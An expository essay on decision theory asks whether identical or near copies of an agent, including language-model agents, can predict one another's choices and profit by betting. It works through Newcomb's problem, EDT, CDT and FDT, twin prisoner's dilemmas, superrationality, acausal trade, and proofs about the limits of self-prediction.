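# Can identical copies of an agent predict one another's choices and profit from it by betting?

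## Copies, bets and the main rules for choosing

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. In most of its problems, the agent can forecast other people's behaviour as if it had no connection with the agent's own choice. That assumption fails when another agent decides in the same way. If two agents apply the same decision procedure (the rule or program that turns what an agent knows and wants into a choice) to the same situation, each can learn something about the other's choice from its own, even if they never communicate and neither can affect the other.

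Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. For most of that time the copies were imaginary, but software now supplies real ones. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that agents built on the same language model already meet in strategic settings. An agent that can foresee a copy's choice has information that others may lack, and it can try to profit from that information by betting. Whether this works depends a good deal on how alike the copies are.

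### How alike two copies can be

An exact copy has the same decision procedure and inputs as the original and no private source of randomness, so it must make the same choice. *Can You Control the Past?* (Carlsmith 2021) describes such a pair: two runs of one deterministic program, far apart, each in a simulated room with an identical whiteboard. Even if they are offered ten million dollars to write different things, they will fail, because they will both think of the same tricks at the same step. The agreement probability, q, is the chance that two agents make the same choice, whichever choice it is. For these twins q equals 1, and they can know this before either has any idea what it will write.

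Exact copies are hard to obtain in practice. According to Kundu and colleagues, two agents built on language models would need the same base model, quantization (the rounding of the model's internal numbers to save memory), software running the model, and prompt instructions. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the two agents would also need the same random draws.

Near copies are agents with the same or a similar procedure but possibly different inputs, roles or random draws. Even a small difference in input can matter a lot. Suppose the twins' rooms are numbered 1 and 2. The program may ignore the number, but if it contains the rule "write *up* in room 1 and *down* in room 2", q drops from 1 to 0. The twins can still predict each other as well as before, even though they no longer agree, because each can in principle work out what the program does with the other's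 number. A buyer and a seller who run the same program are in this position, because they share a procedure but face different questions.

Private randomness limits how well twins can predict each other. If each twin tosses its own coin, which lands heads with probability h, and writes down the result, the two agree with probability h² + (1 − h)². They agree half the time with a fair coin and 82% of the time with a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Each twin knows the other's odds exactly but can know nothing more about how the other's coin will land. The randomness must come from outside the copied program and its inputs, because a random-number generator inside the program, started from the same value, gives both twins the same sequence. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) add, in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, that an observer who cannot predict how a coin will land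 may still predict the decision to toss it as well as any other decision.

Soares, in *Notes on "Can You Control the Past"*, argues that agents that are merely similar need to share only the algorithm behind the decision at hand, which is much smaller than a whole mind. The match does not have to be perfect either. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the example of two calculators adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees one show 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, although either could malfunction.

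With real agents, the evidence of similarity is often just a track record. Kundu and colleagues consider agents that know only that they gave the same responses 95% of the time over extensive testing. But an agent deciding what to do needs to know how much the probability of the other's choice shifts with its own, and that shift can be zero even when agreement is high. For example, two strangers who each independently pick the popular option 95% of the time will agree in 90.5% of cases, though neither one's choice carries any information about the other's.

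### Bets, prices and sure losses

The buyer of a simple bet pays a price, then collects a stake if a stated proposition turns out to be true. If the price is $4 and the stake is $10, the buyer either gains $6 or loses $4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* calls the ratio of price to stake, here 0.4, the "betting quotient".

The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. For a buyer who gives the proposition a probability of 0.5, this bet is worth 0.5 × $6 − 0.5 × $4 = $1. For a buyer who gives it 0.4, the expected value is zero, so $4 is a fair price and the buyer has no reason to prefer either side. Because the fair price depends on a person's probability, two people who disagree can both expect to gain by taking opposite sides of the same bet.

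Prediction markets sell bets as standard contracts. A "Yes" contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, and a "No" contract does the opposite. People commonly take a "Yes" price of $0.60 to mean a 60% chance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to make 10 cents on each contract bought at that price. In principle the event can be anything someone can check afterwards, including what a particular program chooses on a particular day.

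Market prices are only rough probabilities. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 353 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices of political contracts were too close to 50%. Le estimates that a political contract priced at 70 cents on Kalshi a week before settlement has about an 83% chance of paying out. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found that purchases on Polymarket at under 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar overall, but gained about 4 cents per dollar when they grouped related contracts by event and weighted each event equally. A trader can therefore profit from mispriced contracts without any special insight into the event. Anyone who credits a copy's profit to its knowledge of its twin must first rule out this explanation.

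A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent, that together guarantee it a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of an agent that assigns probability 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its denial, so it will pay 51 cents for a bet on either that returns $1 if it wins. If a bookmaker sells it both bets for $1.02, exactly one pays out, so the agent loses 2 cents whatever happens.

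Anyone whose betting quotients break the axioms of probability can also be open to a sure loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that no finite set of ordinary bets guarantees a loss to someone whose quotients obey the axioms. But an agent with consistent probabilities may still be open to a sure loss if it violates some other norm, though it can also decline to bet.

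Two weaker problems, an expected loss and a loss to someone better informed, are easy to confuse with a Dutch book. An agent with an expected loss loses on average but may get lucky. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss the objection that the bookmaker in a genuine Dutch book should know no more than the victim. A bookmaker who had secretly run a copy of the agent beforehand would know more.

### Newcomb's problem

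In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque, and its contents depend on a predictor's earlier forecast of the agent's choice. If the predictor forecast that the agent would take only box B, it put $1,000,000 in box B. If it forecast that the agent would take both boxes, it left box B empty. The agent knows all of this, and knows that the forecast is right 99% of the time.

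| | Forecast: box B alone | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Philosophers have not settled which choice is right. In a 2009 survey that Carlsmith cites, 31% favoured two boxes, 21% favoured one, and 47% gave some other answer.

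Copies matter here because one way to predict an agent so well is to build a model of it and see what the model does. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as the agent having a "twin" inside the predictor's mind. If the agent is a deterministic program and the predictor has its source code, the forecast can be perfect. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. David Lewis observed in 1979 that when the players are psychological twins, each faces the same problem as an agent dealing with such a predictor.

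### Three ways to value an act

Under all three relevant theories, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. This is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The theories differ on which probability to use.

In evidential decision theory (EDT) it is the probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the act. The formula goes back to Richard Jeffrey's book of 1965, as Armendt notes:

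V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the act, o runs over the outcomes, and U(o) is the value of an outcome, in this case in dollars. For a predictor that is right 99% of the time:

- Box B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

(Yudkowsky and Soares give the first sum as $999,000 in their discussion of EDT, which is a misprint.) An EDT agent takes one box, and with these payoffs it would do so for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate. The formula is awkward for an agent that knows itself well, because a probability conditional on an act has no standard definition if the agent is already certain that it will not perform that act. The formula then gives no value for that act to compare with the others.

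Causal decision theory (CDT) holds fixed whatever the act does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives several versions of the rule. In the one that Lewis proposed in 1981, the agent considers each hypothesis K about how the things it cares about depend causally on its acts, and weights it by its present probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K and a)

The act does not appear in P(K), and this is what separates the rule from EDT's. In Newcomb's problem there are two hypotheses, that box B is full and that it is empty. Let p be the agent's probability that it is full:

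- Box B alone: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one for every value of p, so a CDT agent takes both. The predictor's accuracy affects only p. An agent that expects to take both boxes should set p at 0.01, which makes taking one box worth $10,000 and taking both worth $11,000. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives an expected value of $11,000 for CDT and $990,000 for EDT. Those figures are correct as average winnings, but a CDT agent never compares them, because it treats its choice as having no effect on whether the box was filled.

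Defenders of CDT accept that one-boxers leave richer, but reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. They can even grant that a sensible person would, before the forecast, cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still insist that taking one box is a mistake. How much the choice matters under each theory depends on the sums in the boxes. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues raise the amount in box A to $980,000. The two acts then tie at $990,000 under EDT, while under CDT taking both boxes is better by $980,000.

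Functional decision theory (FDT) is the newest of the three. Yudkowsky and Soares set it out in 2017, after Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, had already proposed that an agent should represent itself as a computation that may be running in more than one place. An FDT agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output wherever anyone runs or models it. The contrast with CDT is easiest to see in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where do(X = x) means: set X to x, update everything that depends on X, and leave the rest alone. With E for expected value and V for the money won:

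- CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(act = a))
- FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(output of the decision procedure = a))

The forecast depends on what the procedure outputs, because the predictor made it by modelling the procedure. The physical act comes later and does not affect it. The probability of a full box is 0.99 if the output is set to "one box" and 0.01 if it is set to "both". The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000 respectively, as under EDT.

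EDT and FDT recommend different choices when a correlation does not come from anyone running or modelling the agent's decision procedure. Suppose a lesion causes both a liking for cigarettes and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Choosing to smoke is evidence of having the lesion, which is a reason to abstain under standard EDT. CDT and FDT agents smoke, since the lesion depends neither on the act nor on the procedure's output. Some refined versions of EDT also permit smoking, but they lead to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

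FDT also has a gap, because the agent must know which facts depend on its procedure's output, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working this out. The answer is obvious for an exact copy, but nobody knows how to find it for an agent that agreed on 95% of past test questions. By contrast, an EDT agent needs only the conditional probabilities, and a CDT agent ignores the link when the two agents cannot affect each other.

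### Who would be paying whom

Whether copies can profit by betting is really three questions, which differ in where the money comes from.

When a copy bets against its own copy, one side's gain is the other's loss, and both sides use the same procedure.

Can copies win money from other people by betting on one another's choices? Suppose a contract on what a program will do tomorrow sells for 60 cents, and one of the traders is another run of the same program.

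Other people may also be able to win money from copies. Someone who has the program can run it to see how it responds to a particular offer before deciding whether to make that offer.

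## Thought experiments in which an agent faces its own copy

The simplest way to study copies is to have two of them play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Nozick described such a game between twins in the paper that introduced Newcomb's problem. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, then showed that making the payoffs of Newcomb's problem symmetrical produces a prisoner's dilemma, with each player in the position of Newcomb's agent. Brams argued that the players have a way out of the dilemma if each can also predict the other, with one as leader and the other as follower.

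Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, went further and argued that the two puzzles are the same. In this version, each of two separated prisoners may take $1,000 from a transparent box, which Lewis calls ratting. Declining earns a prisoner nothing but gives the other prisoner $1 million. Each prisoner can therefore be sure of $1,000 and may also get $1 million, depending on something he cannot influence. In Newcomb's problem, the million depends on a forecast of the agent's choice. Lewis argues that the forecast need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make the forecast, provided the money depends on some process whose outcome could have supported one. The best such process is to build a replica of the agent, put it in the same situation and see what it does. The replica might be a flesh-and-blood duplicate or a pattern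 of bits in a computer, but the most readily available one is another person facing the same choice, such as the other prisoner.

The replica can also be a poor one. Lewis averages the probability that the replica will match the agent if the agent takes the $1,000 and the probability that it will match if the agent declines. EDT and CDT disagree whenever this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller prize divided by the larger one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1 million, the threshold is 0.5005.

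### A worked example

Smaller numbers make the disagreement easier to follow. The table gives the agent's own payoff, and the copy faces the same table.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the agent expects its copy to match it with probability q, whichever act it chooses. Under EDT the two acts are worth:

- Cooperate: q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1
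- Defect: q × 0 + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − 2q

Cooperating is better when 2q − 1 > 2 − 2q, which means q > 3/4. Lewis's formula gives the same threshold. The table is his game with prizes of 1 and 2, minus an entry fee of 1, so the ratio r is 1/2 and (1 + r)/2 is 3/4.

A CDT agent uses p, its present probability that the copy will cooperate, and keeps p the same for both acts:

- Cooperate: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1
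- Defect: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p

Defecting is better by 1 for every p, so the CDT agent defects at every q, including q = 1. An FDT agent cooperates with an exact copy because both twins compute the same decision procedure, as *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* explains.

The 3/4 threshold is easy to misuse, because agreeing more than 3/4 of the time is not always enough for EDT to recommend cooperating. In this game, the probability that the copy cooperates if the agent cooperates must exceed the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects by more than 1/2. Two strangers who independently favour the same act can agree far more than 3/4 of the time, but because their choices are independent, the two probabilities are equal and an EDT agent in that position defects.

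### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reprints his June 1983 magazine column about a prisoner's dilemma he ran with twenty friends. Each friend chose C (cooperate) or D (defect) once, and that choice was their move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Each player would have earned $57 if all twenty had cooperated and $19 if all had defected.

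The argument for C starts with an analogy to arithmetic. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both write 39, even if they never communicate. Likewise, if reasoning alone determines the move, and all the players rely on it alone, they will all send the same letter. Everyone then gets $57 if that letter is C and $19 if it is D, so a player who sees this should send C. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason like this and count on one another to do so. Certain cooperation is still best if they can randomise. If both players in a pair cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which is highest at p = 1.

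But the symmetry shows only that rational players will choose alike. A defender of CDT can accept that and add that they will all send D.

Fourteen of the twenty sent D and earned $43 each. The other six, one of whom had tossed a coin, sent C and earned $15 each. Hofstadter had mixed success in predicting the choices. Five of the first seven calls were for defection, which extrapolates to about 14 to 6 among twenty players. That matched the final count, though with some luck, given so small a sample. But he expected one wife to cooperate and her husband to defect, and they did the opposite.

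In another of his games, players who all make the same choice are certain to fail. A trillionaire offers $1 billion to twenty players who cannot communicate. If exactly one of them sends a telegram, that player wins the money. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. Superrational players should each roll a die and send a telegram with probability p. Each player's chance of winning is then p(1 − p)¹⁹, which is highest at p = 1/20. That gives each player just under a 1.9% chance of winning and an average payoff of about $19 million. The dice have to be independent, since twenty exact copies would all roll the same number and win nothing.

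A player whose die roll rules out sending a telegram will be tempted to send one anyway. If the other nineteen follow their dice, there is about a 38% chance that none of them sends, so sending has an expected value of about $377 million. Hofstadter answers that someone who ignores a bad roll never really decided to follow the die. A CDT agent that trusted the others to follow their dice would still send.

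Knowing that others are similar can also do harm. Bob Wolf, a mathematician friend of Hofstadter's, proposed a game in which each of twenty people can press a button for a sure $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Suppose each of the others holds back independently with probability x. Holding back then pays $1,000 × x¹⁹ on average, which is more than $100 only if x is above about 0.886. A player who notices a slight doubt in himself has reason to think the others feel it too, which gives him more reason to doubt. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt", and thinks quick reasoners may do worse than slow ones.

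### Writing on a distant whiteboard

Carlsmith's case for cooperation uses exact copies: two identical deterministic programs in identical rooms. Each cares only about its own money, and can either send $1 million to the other or take $1,000 for itself. The rooms are so far apart that even a signal traveling at the speed of light could not reveal one program's choice to the other in time to affect it. Since both programs will make the same choice, each ends up with $1 million if they send the money or $1,000 if they don't.

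A CDT agent takes the thousand. If it starts out 99% sure that its copy will do the same, it values sending the million at $10,000 and taking the thousand at $11,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. Carlsmith objects that $10,000 is the wrong number, because this program knows that if it sent the million, it would certainly receive a million.

To show how odd the situation is, Carlsmith imagines wanting a particular sentence to appear on the twin's whiteboard. The program only has to write the sentence on its own board, and when the twins meet afterwards they will find it on both. Carlsmith regards this as a kind of non-causal control. Leslie (1991) had called a similar relation "quasi-causing". In Leslie's example, someone who has a double in another half of the universe and wants a bird killed there need only throw a stone here.

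The twins do not have to act at the same time either. Suppose someone copies the program on Monday and it makes its choice on Friday. What Monday's program would do with Friday's inputs was already settled on Monday. Carlsmith argues that the program still decides on Friday what that answer had been all along, and that anyone can check this by running the untouched Monday copy on Friday's inputs. This does not change the past, but in a deterministic world the future is just as fixed, and people still think of themselves as choosing it.

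Small differences between the twins need not undermine the argument. If one twin wore a blue hat and the other a red one, they would probably still press the same button. Their choices are less likely to match if only one twin sees a light that means "your copy has already chosen", because some agents reason differently after seeing it.

Soares prefers to say that the procedure the twins share governs both of them, and that neither twin controls the other. On this view, the CDT agent's mistake is to include two impossible outcomes in its payoff table. With those removed, cooperating is clearly better.

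However, determinism rules out more than the two mismatched outcomes. If the program is going to defect, mutual cooperation is impossible too. Anyone who wants to exclude the mismatched outcomes but keep both matching ones needs a reason for treating them differently. An EDT agent has one, since it does not yet know which button it will press but knows that both copies will press the same one. It is harder to find such a reason for FDT, as one of its critics has emphasized.

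### Replies from defenders of CDT

Lewis accepts that the twins behave as described but would still defect. He argues that however alike the prisoners are, and however sure they are of deciding alike, each "would be ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted". On this view, the agent's choice is evidence about the copy but has no effect on it, just as refusing to read the morning paper doesn't change an election result.

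Two years later, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis defended the reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and added that the million was never available to two-boxers. Applied to twins, the reply would be that a cooperator does well because its twin cooperated, and would have done better still by defecting. But the twins' game has no predictor, and Carlsmith points out that nobody in it is rewarding irrationality.

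Lewis did not expect this to persuade his opponents. He imagined a predictor that announces it will leave a million for whoever makes the choice EDT counts as irrational. Such a predictor is impossible, because once the agent believes the announcement, EDT counts the choice that promises the million as rational. An evidentialist can therefore deny that a reliable predictor that announces its plan ever rewards what EDT counts as irrational. Lewis called the result a standoff.

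In Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, the twins each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent, while a lone confessor goes free and the other serves ten. Schwarz thinks it would be insane for a selfish twin to stay silent. For a designer who wants agents that cooperate, he recommends agents that follow CDT and care about each other. With these prison terms, a twin that cares equally about both does better by staying silent if the other stays silent, and equally well either way if the other confesses. With the payoffs in the table above, such an agent does strictly better by cooperating, whatever the other does. This is useful advice for a designer, but it doesn't resolve the original puzzle, which is about agents that care only for themselves.

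Schwarz also sees a technical problem in FDT. The agent has to suppose that its decision procedure gives an output that it mathematically cannot give. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so the false supposition that the procedure outputs *cooperate* would imply both that the twin cooperates and that it defects. FDT needs a way of supposing that blocks the unwanted conclusions, and Schwarz says nobody has a good model of one. He asks why the agent should not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that cooperates here, which is at least possible.

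He also doubts that FDT agents do better in general. Suppose someone is deciding whether to have a child, knows that having one would make their own life miserable, and believes that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, this person would probably not exist. Under FDT, anyone who prefers a miserable life to not existing should therefore have the child. A CDT agent would decline and live more happily.

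### When an agent knows itself too well

An EDT agent cooperates with its twin because its own choice is evidence about what the twin will choose. If the agent already knows enough about itself, its choice may give it no new evidence about the twin.

Suppose a designer picks one of two programs at random and runs it twice. One program cooperates 90% of the time and the other 10%, and each run makes its own random draw. An EDT agent that is one of these runs, and doesn't know which program it is, should expect its twin to match its choice 82% of the time. Cooperating is then worth 0.64 and defecting 0.36, so it cooperates. If it learns that it is the more cooperative program, it should expect its twin to cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever it does itself. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 and defecting 1.8, so it defects, even though the twins agree as often as before.

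Philosophers have known a version of this argument since the early 1980s as the "tickle" defence of EDT. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains that a tickle is a reliable signal of the hidden fact that the act would otherwise be evidence for. Once the agent has felt the tickle, the act adds no information about that fact. Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has such a signal in its own beliefs and desires, because whatever makes its choice predictable must influence the choice through them. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, applies this to twins and concludes that an EDT agent fully aware of its beliefs and desires will rat on its twin.

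Scott Buresh, one of Hofstadter's friends, did something similar without the theory. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He then treated that number as fixed and defected.

The link can come back if agents sometimes fail to do what they have chosen. In a variant by Bas van Fraassen that Armendt discusses, each prisoner may decide to rat but cooperate by mistake, or the reverse, and the two tend to make these slips together. A prisoner who knows all their own beliefs and desires still can't tell whether they are about to slip, so their act is again evidence about what the other will do, and EDT again favours cooperating.

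Self-knowledge also takes time to acquire. In Brian Skyrms's model of Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent keeps shifting towards whichever act currently looks better. While undecided, it sees a strong link between its act and the prediction, so it moves towards taking one box. The link weakens as the agent becomes surer of either act, until both acts look equally good and the agent stops just short of a decision. In Huttegger's model, the link instead weakens as deliberation goes on, whichever act the agent is leaning towards, and the agent ends up taking both boxes from almost any starting point.

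That assumption cannot hold for an agent that knows it faces an exact copy. Until the agent chooses, the probability that the two choices match is 1, and no fact about the agent's beliefs or desires can lower it unless that fact also determines what the agent will do. Lewis notes that an agent that is still deliberating cannot be sure what it will do, so it must be uncertain about its beliefs, its desires or the standard of rationality it will follow.

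Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, holds that for an EDT agent, another's choice is correlated with its own act only if that choice carries information about the act that the agent lacks. A perfect predictor meets this condition. If a predictor is only moderately good and knows no more about the agent than the agent itself knows, the condition isn't met, so an EDT agent takes both boxes. Demski concludes that EDT agents would defect against their twins much more readily than people usually think, which seems right for near copies.

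### Trading with agents that are not copies

Acausal trade extends the argument to agents with different goals. For example, one agent might value time but have mostly space to offer, while another values space but has mostly time. Each could help the other by giving up something it values less. They cannot communicate, and they may have no direct evidence of each other's existence. Each helps only because it takes its own decision to help as a sign that the other will do the same.

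Suppose, as in the table, that a favour takes 1 from the giver and gives 2 to the receiver. Let e be the probability that a suitable partner exists, and d the amount by which doing the favour raises the probability that such a partner returns it. Under evidential reasoning, the favour is worthwhile if 2 × e × d > 1. For an exact copy that certainly exists, e and d are both 1. If the partner is only 60% likely to exist, d has to be above 0.83, and if the partner is 50% likely or less, even a perfect correlation is not enough.

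There are also good reasons to expect d to be low. Copies match without understanding each other, but trading partners have to work out what the other wants, whether the other is making the same effort, and whether it would return a favour. An agent that can predict a partner who cannot predict it back has little reason to return anything. Programs that can read each other's code can work these things out more easily, but distant strangers have to guess. Carlsmith raises an extreme case in which a reader of a history of First World War prison camps hopes that the guards were kind, and wonders whether that is a weak reason to be kinder today.

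If an altruist's choice is only weakly linked to the choices of other agents, a large number of such agents could make up for it. MacAskill and colleagues describe a Newcomb's problem in which box A holds one dose of a life-saving cure and box B holds ten doses or none. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, EDT favours taking only box B by 8.8 lives, and CDT favours taking both boxes by one life. If N other agents face the same problem and choose the same way, the stakes under EDT grow to 8.8 × (N + 1) lives, while under CDT they stay at one. An altruist who gives EDT only a 1% chance of being right, and weighs each theory's stakes by its probability, should take only box B if there are at least eleven other agents. This argument assumes that the values the two theories assign can be compared on one scale and that it makes sense to hedge between theories of rationality, both of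 which are open to dispute.

### What thought experiments can settle

Working out what EDT or CDT implies is mostly arithmetic once the payoffs and probabilities are fixed. Thought experiments have done much less to show which theory is right. Carlsmith finds it crazy to defect against a perfect copy, and Schwarz finds it insane to cooperate. Discussing a similar case involving blackmail, Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Knowing which theory reasoners come to favour would not help much either. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that a language model became somewhat more sympathetic to CDT after training on games of this kind, but this shows what the training did and is little reason to think CDT is right.

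The two sides agree on what the copy will do. Lewis would have ratted on a perfect replica while fully expecting the replica to rat on him, so an agent can predict its copy's choice without believing it has any control over that choice.

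## Proofs about what a copy can foresee

An agent that faces an exact copy, like the twins in the simulated rooms, can be sure that both will make the same choice without yet knowing what it will be. Someone who starts the same program on two computers to find the billionth prime knows at once that both will print the same number, but has to wait to learn which one.

While an agent is deciding, its copy's choice is the output of a procedure that the agent is still running. To predict the copy, the agent would have to know its own decision before making it. This is sometimes provably impossible. In other cases the agent can get around the problem, though most ways of doing so have drawbacks.

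### Running the copy to see what it does

Two copies of a program can't predict each other by the obvious method, which is for each to run the other. Suppose two players submit the same program to play a game, and each copy can read the other's source code. If the program begins by running its opponent, the first copy runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on. No run ever gets past its opening step, so neither player ever moves.

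Counting steps also shows that no program can simulate an exact copy of itself in full and then respond to the result. Suppose the program finishes in T steps. Its copy does too, so a step-by-step simulation of the copy takes at least T steps, and the program needs at least one more to act on the result. The program would then take at least T + 1 steps, which contradicts the assumption that it finishes in T.

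A programmer can stop the regress by limiting its depth, for example by having the tenth nested run assume that its opponent cooperates. But each run then needs to know how deep it is, so the runs have different inputs and are only near copies, which may choose differently. If each run does the opposite of what the run it simulates does, the simulated choice is always the opposite of the real one.

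### Programs that do the opposite

The diagonal argument shows that no method, even one cleverer than simulation, can correctly predict every program. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The method would either predict this program wrongly or never answer. The argument assumes only that the program can use the method too.

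More powerful predictors have the same problem. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. A machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that it cannot in general predict other machines with one.

The main example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs and each can predict the other. If the first is going to show heads, the second predicts this and shows tails. But the first predicts that and also shows tails, which contradicts the assumption that it was going to show heads. The game theorist Ken Binmore observed that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly,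 but not while also playing against them.

An exact copy is easier to predict when the agent wants to match it. If a forecast that the copy will cooperate leads the agent to cooperate, the copy cooperates too and the forecast comes true. If the agent wants to choose differently from its copy, the same forecast leads both to defect. The agent then can't make a correct forecast, even though it knows that the two choices will be the same.

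### Who has time to finish

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, applied a similar argument to people. Scriven considered a person who must pick one of several options and wants above all to prove a predictor wrong. This person knows all the information the predictor is using and has time to work out what it implies before choosing. If it implied that they would take a certain option, they would discover this and take another. So the information must imply either a false forecast or none. True information can't imply anything false, so Scriven concluded that information that is both complete and true implies no forecast of the choice.

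Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help, since the chooser can reconstruct it. A third person who watches both may know that the chooser will avoid the predicted option, but this does little to narrow down the choice if there are many other options. Scriven did not think any of this refuted determinism, because an observer can still explain the choice afterwards. The argument also applies to a computer programmed to contradict its predictor.

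David Lewis, who later wrote about the twins' dilemma, and Jane Shelby Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They found that the argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out everything the chooser will do, including the chooser's attempt to reconstruct the forecast, and the chooser has to work out everything the predictor will do. How much computation each needs therefore depends on how much the other does.

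For instance, suppose that the predictor and the chooser can each finish only by doing more steps than the other. If the predictor can do a million steps and the chooser a thousand, only the predictor finishes, and its forecast is right. If the numbers are reversed, the chooser evades prediction. If both can do the same number of steps, neither finishes and the predictor has to guess. A chooser with enough computing power can evade any given predictor, but that doesn't make it safe from every predictor, because another can have more computing power still.

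Scriven could answer that the chooser can wait until the predictor has finished. But if the chooser can have unlimited time, so can the predictor, and then neither ever stops. Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

Exact copies always have the same amount of computing power. If foreseeing a choice takes more computation than making it, neither copy can foresee the other's choice, but an outsider with a faster computer may be able to foresee both.

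### Learning from a track record

An agent that cannot compute another's choice may still learn to predict it from experience. Suppose two players meet repeatedly, and each sees what the other did. A Bayesian player starts with probabilities for the strategies the other might be following, revises them after each round, and always plays what then looks best. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that the players' forecasts become accurate if each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability to the strategy the other is actually following. Play also comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's.

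*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that it is hard to meet this condition just by allowing for every strategy the opponent might use. No player can learn to predict them all. For any rule that forecasts the opponent's next move, there is a possible opponent who plays left whenever the rule gives left a probability of at most 1/2, and right otherwise. The rule's forecasts are then off by at least 1/2 in every round. So each player has to focus on a limited set of strategies that it can learn to recognise.

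Nachbar requires this set to be "neutral". It can't depend on the payoffs, and it has to treat the players and their actions alike. If it contains a strategy, it also contains trivial variants, such as the same strategy with left and right swapped. It doesn't shrink when a player gains new actions. For every strategy that randomises, it includes a non-random one that uses some of the same moves. The strategies below some limit of complexity form such a set.

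The theorem covers games in which neither player has a strategy that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the other does. If the players care little enough about the future, no beliefs let both of them learn to predict every strategy in the set and also find a best reply within it. This holds in matching pennies and rock–paper–scissors however much the players care about the future. Players who optimise then choose strategies their opponents were certain they would not use.

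Nachbar's working version (1996) illustrates this with matching pennies. Each player thinks the other always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses a fair coin. A best reply is to open with whichever move looks better given the player's initial beliefs, and then settle on whatever beats the opponent's first move. Suppose these beliefs lead both players to open with heads. The first player, who wants to match, sticks with heads, while the second switches to tails for good. From then on, the second player wins every round. The first has seen both heads and tails, so it concludes that its opponent is tossing a coin. Every move is equally good against a coin, so the first player sees no reason to change and keeps losing.

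Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that Nachbar's learning requirement is too strong, because players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every possible strategy. Under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn to play an equilibrium in an important class of games, including coordination games.

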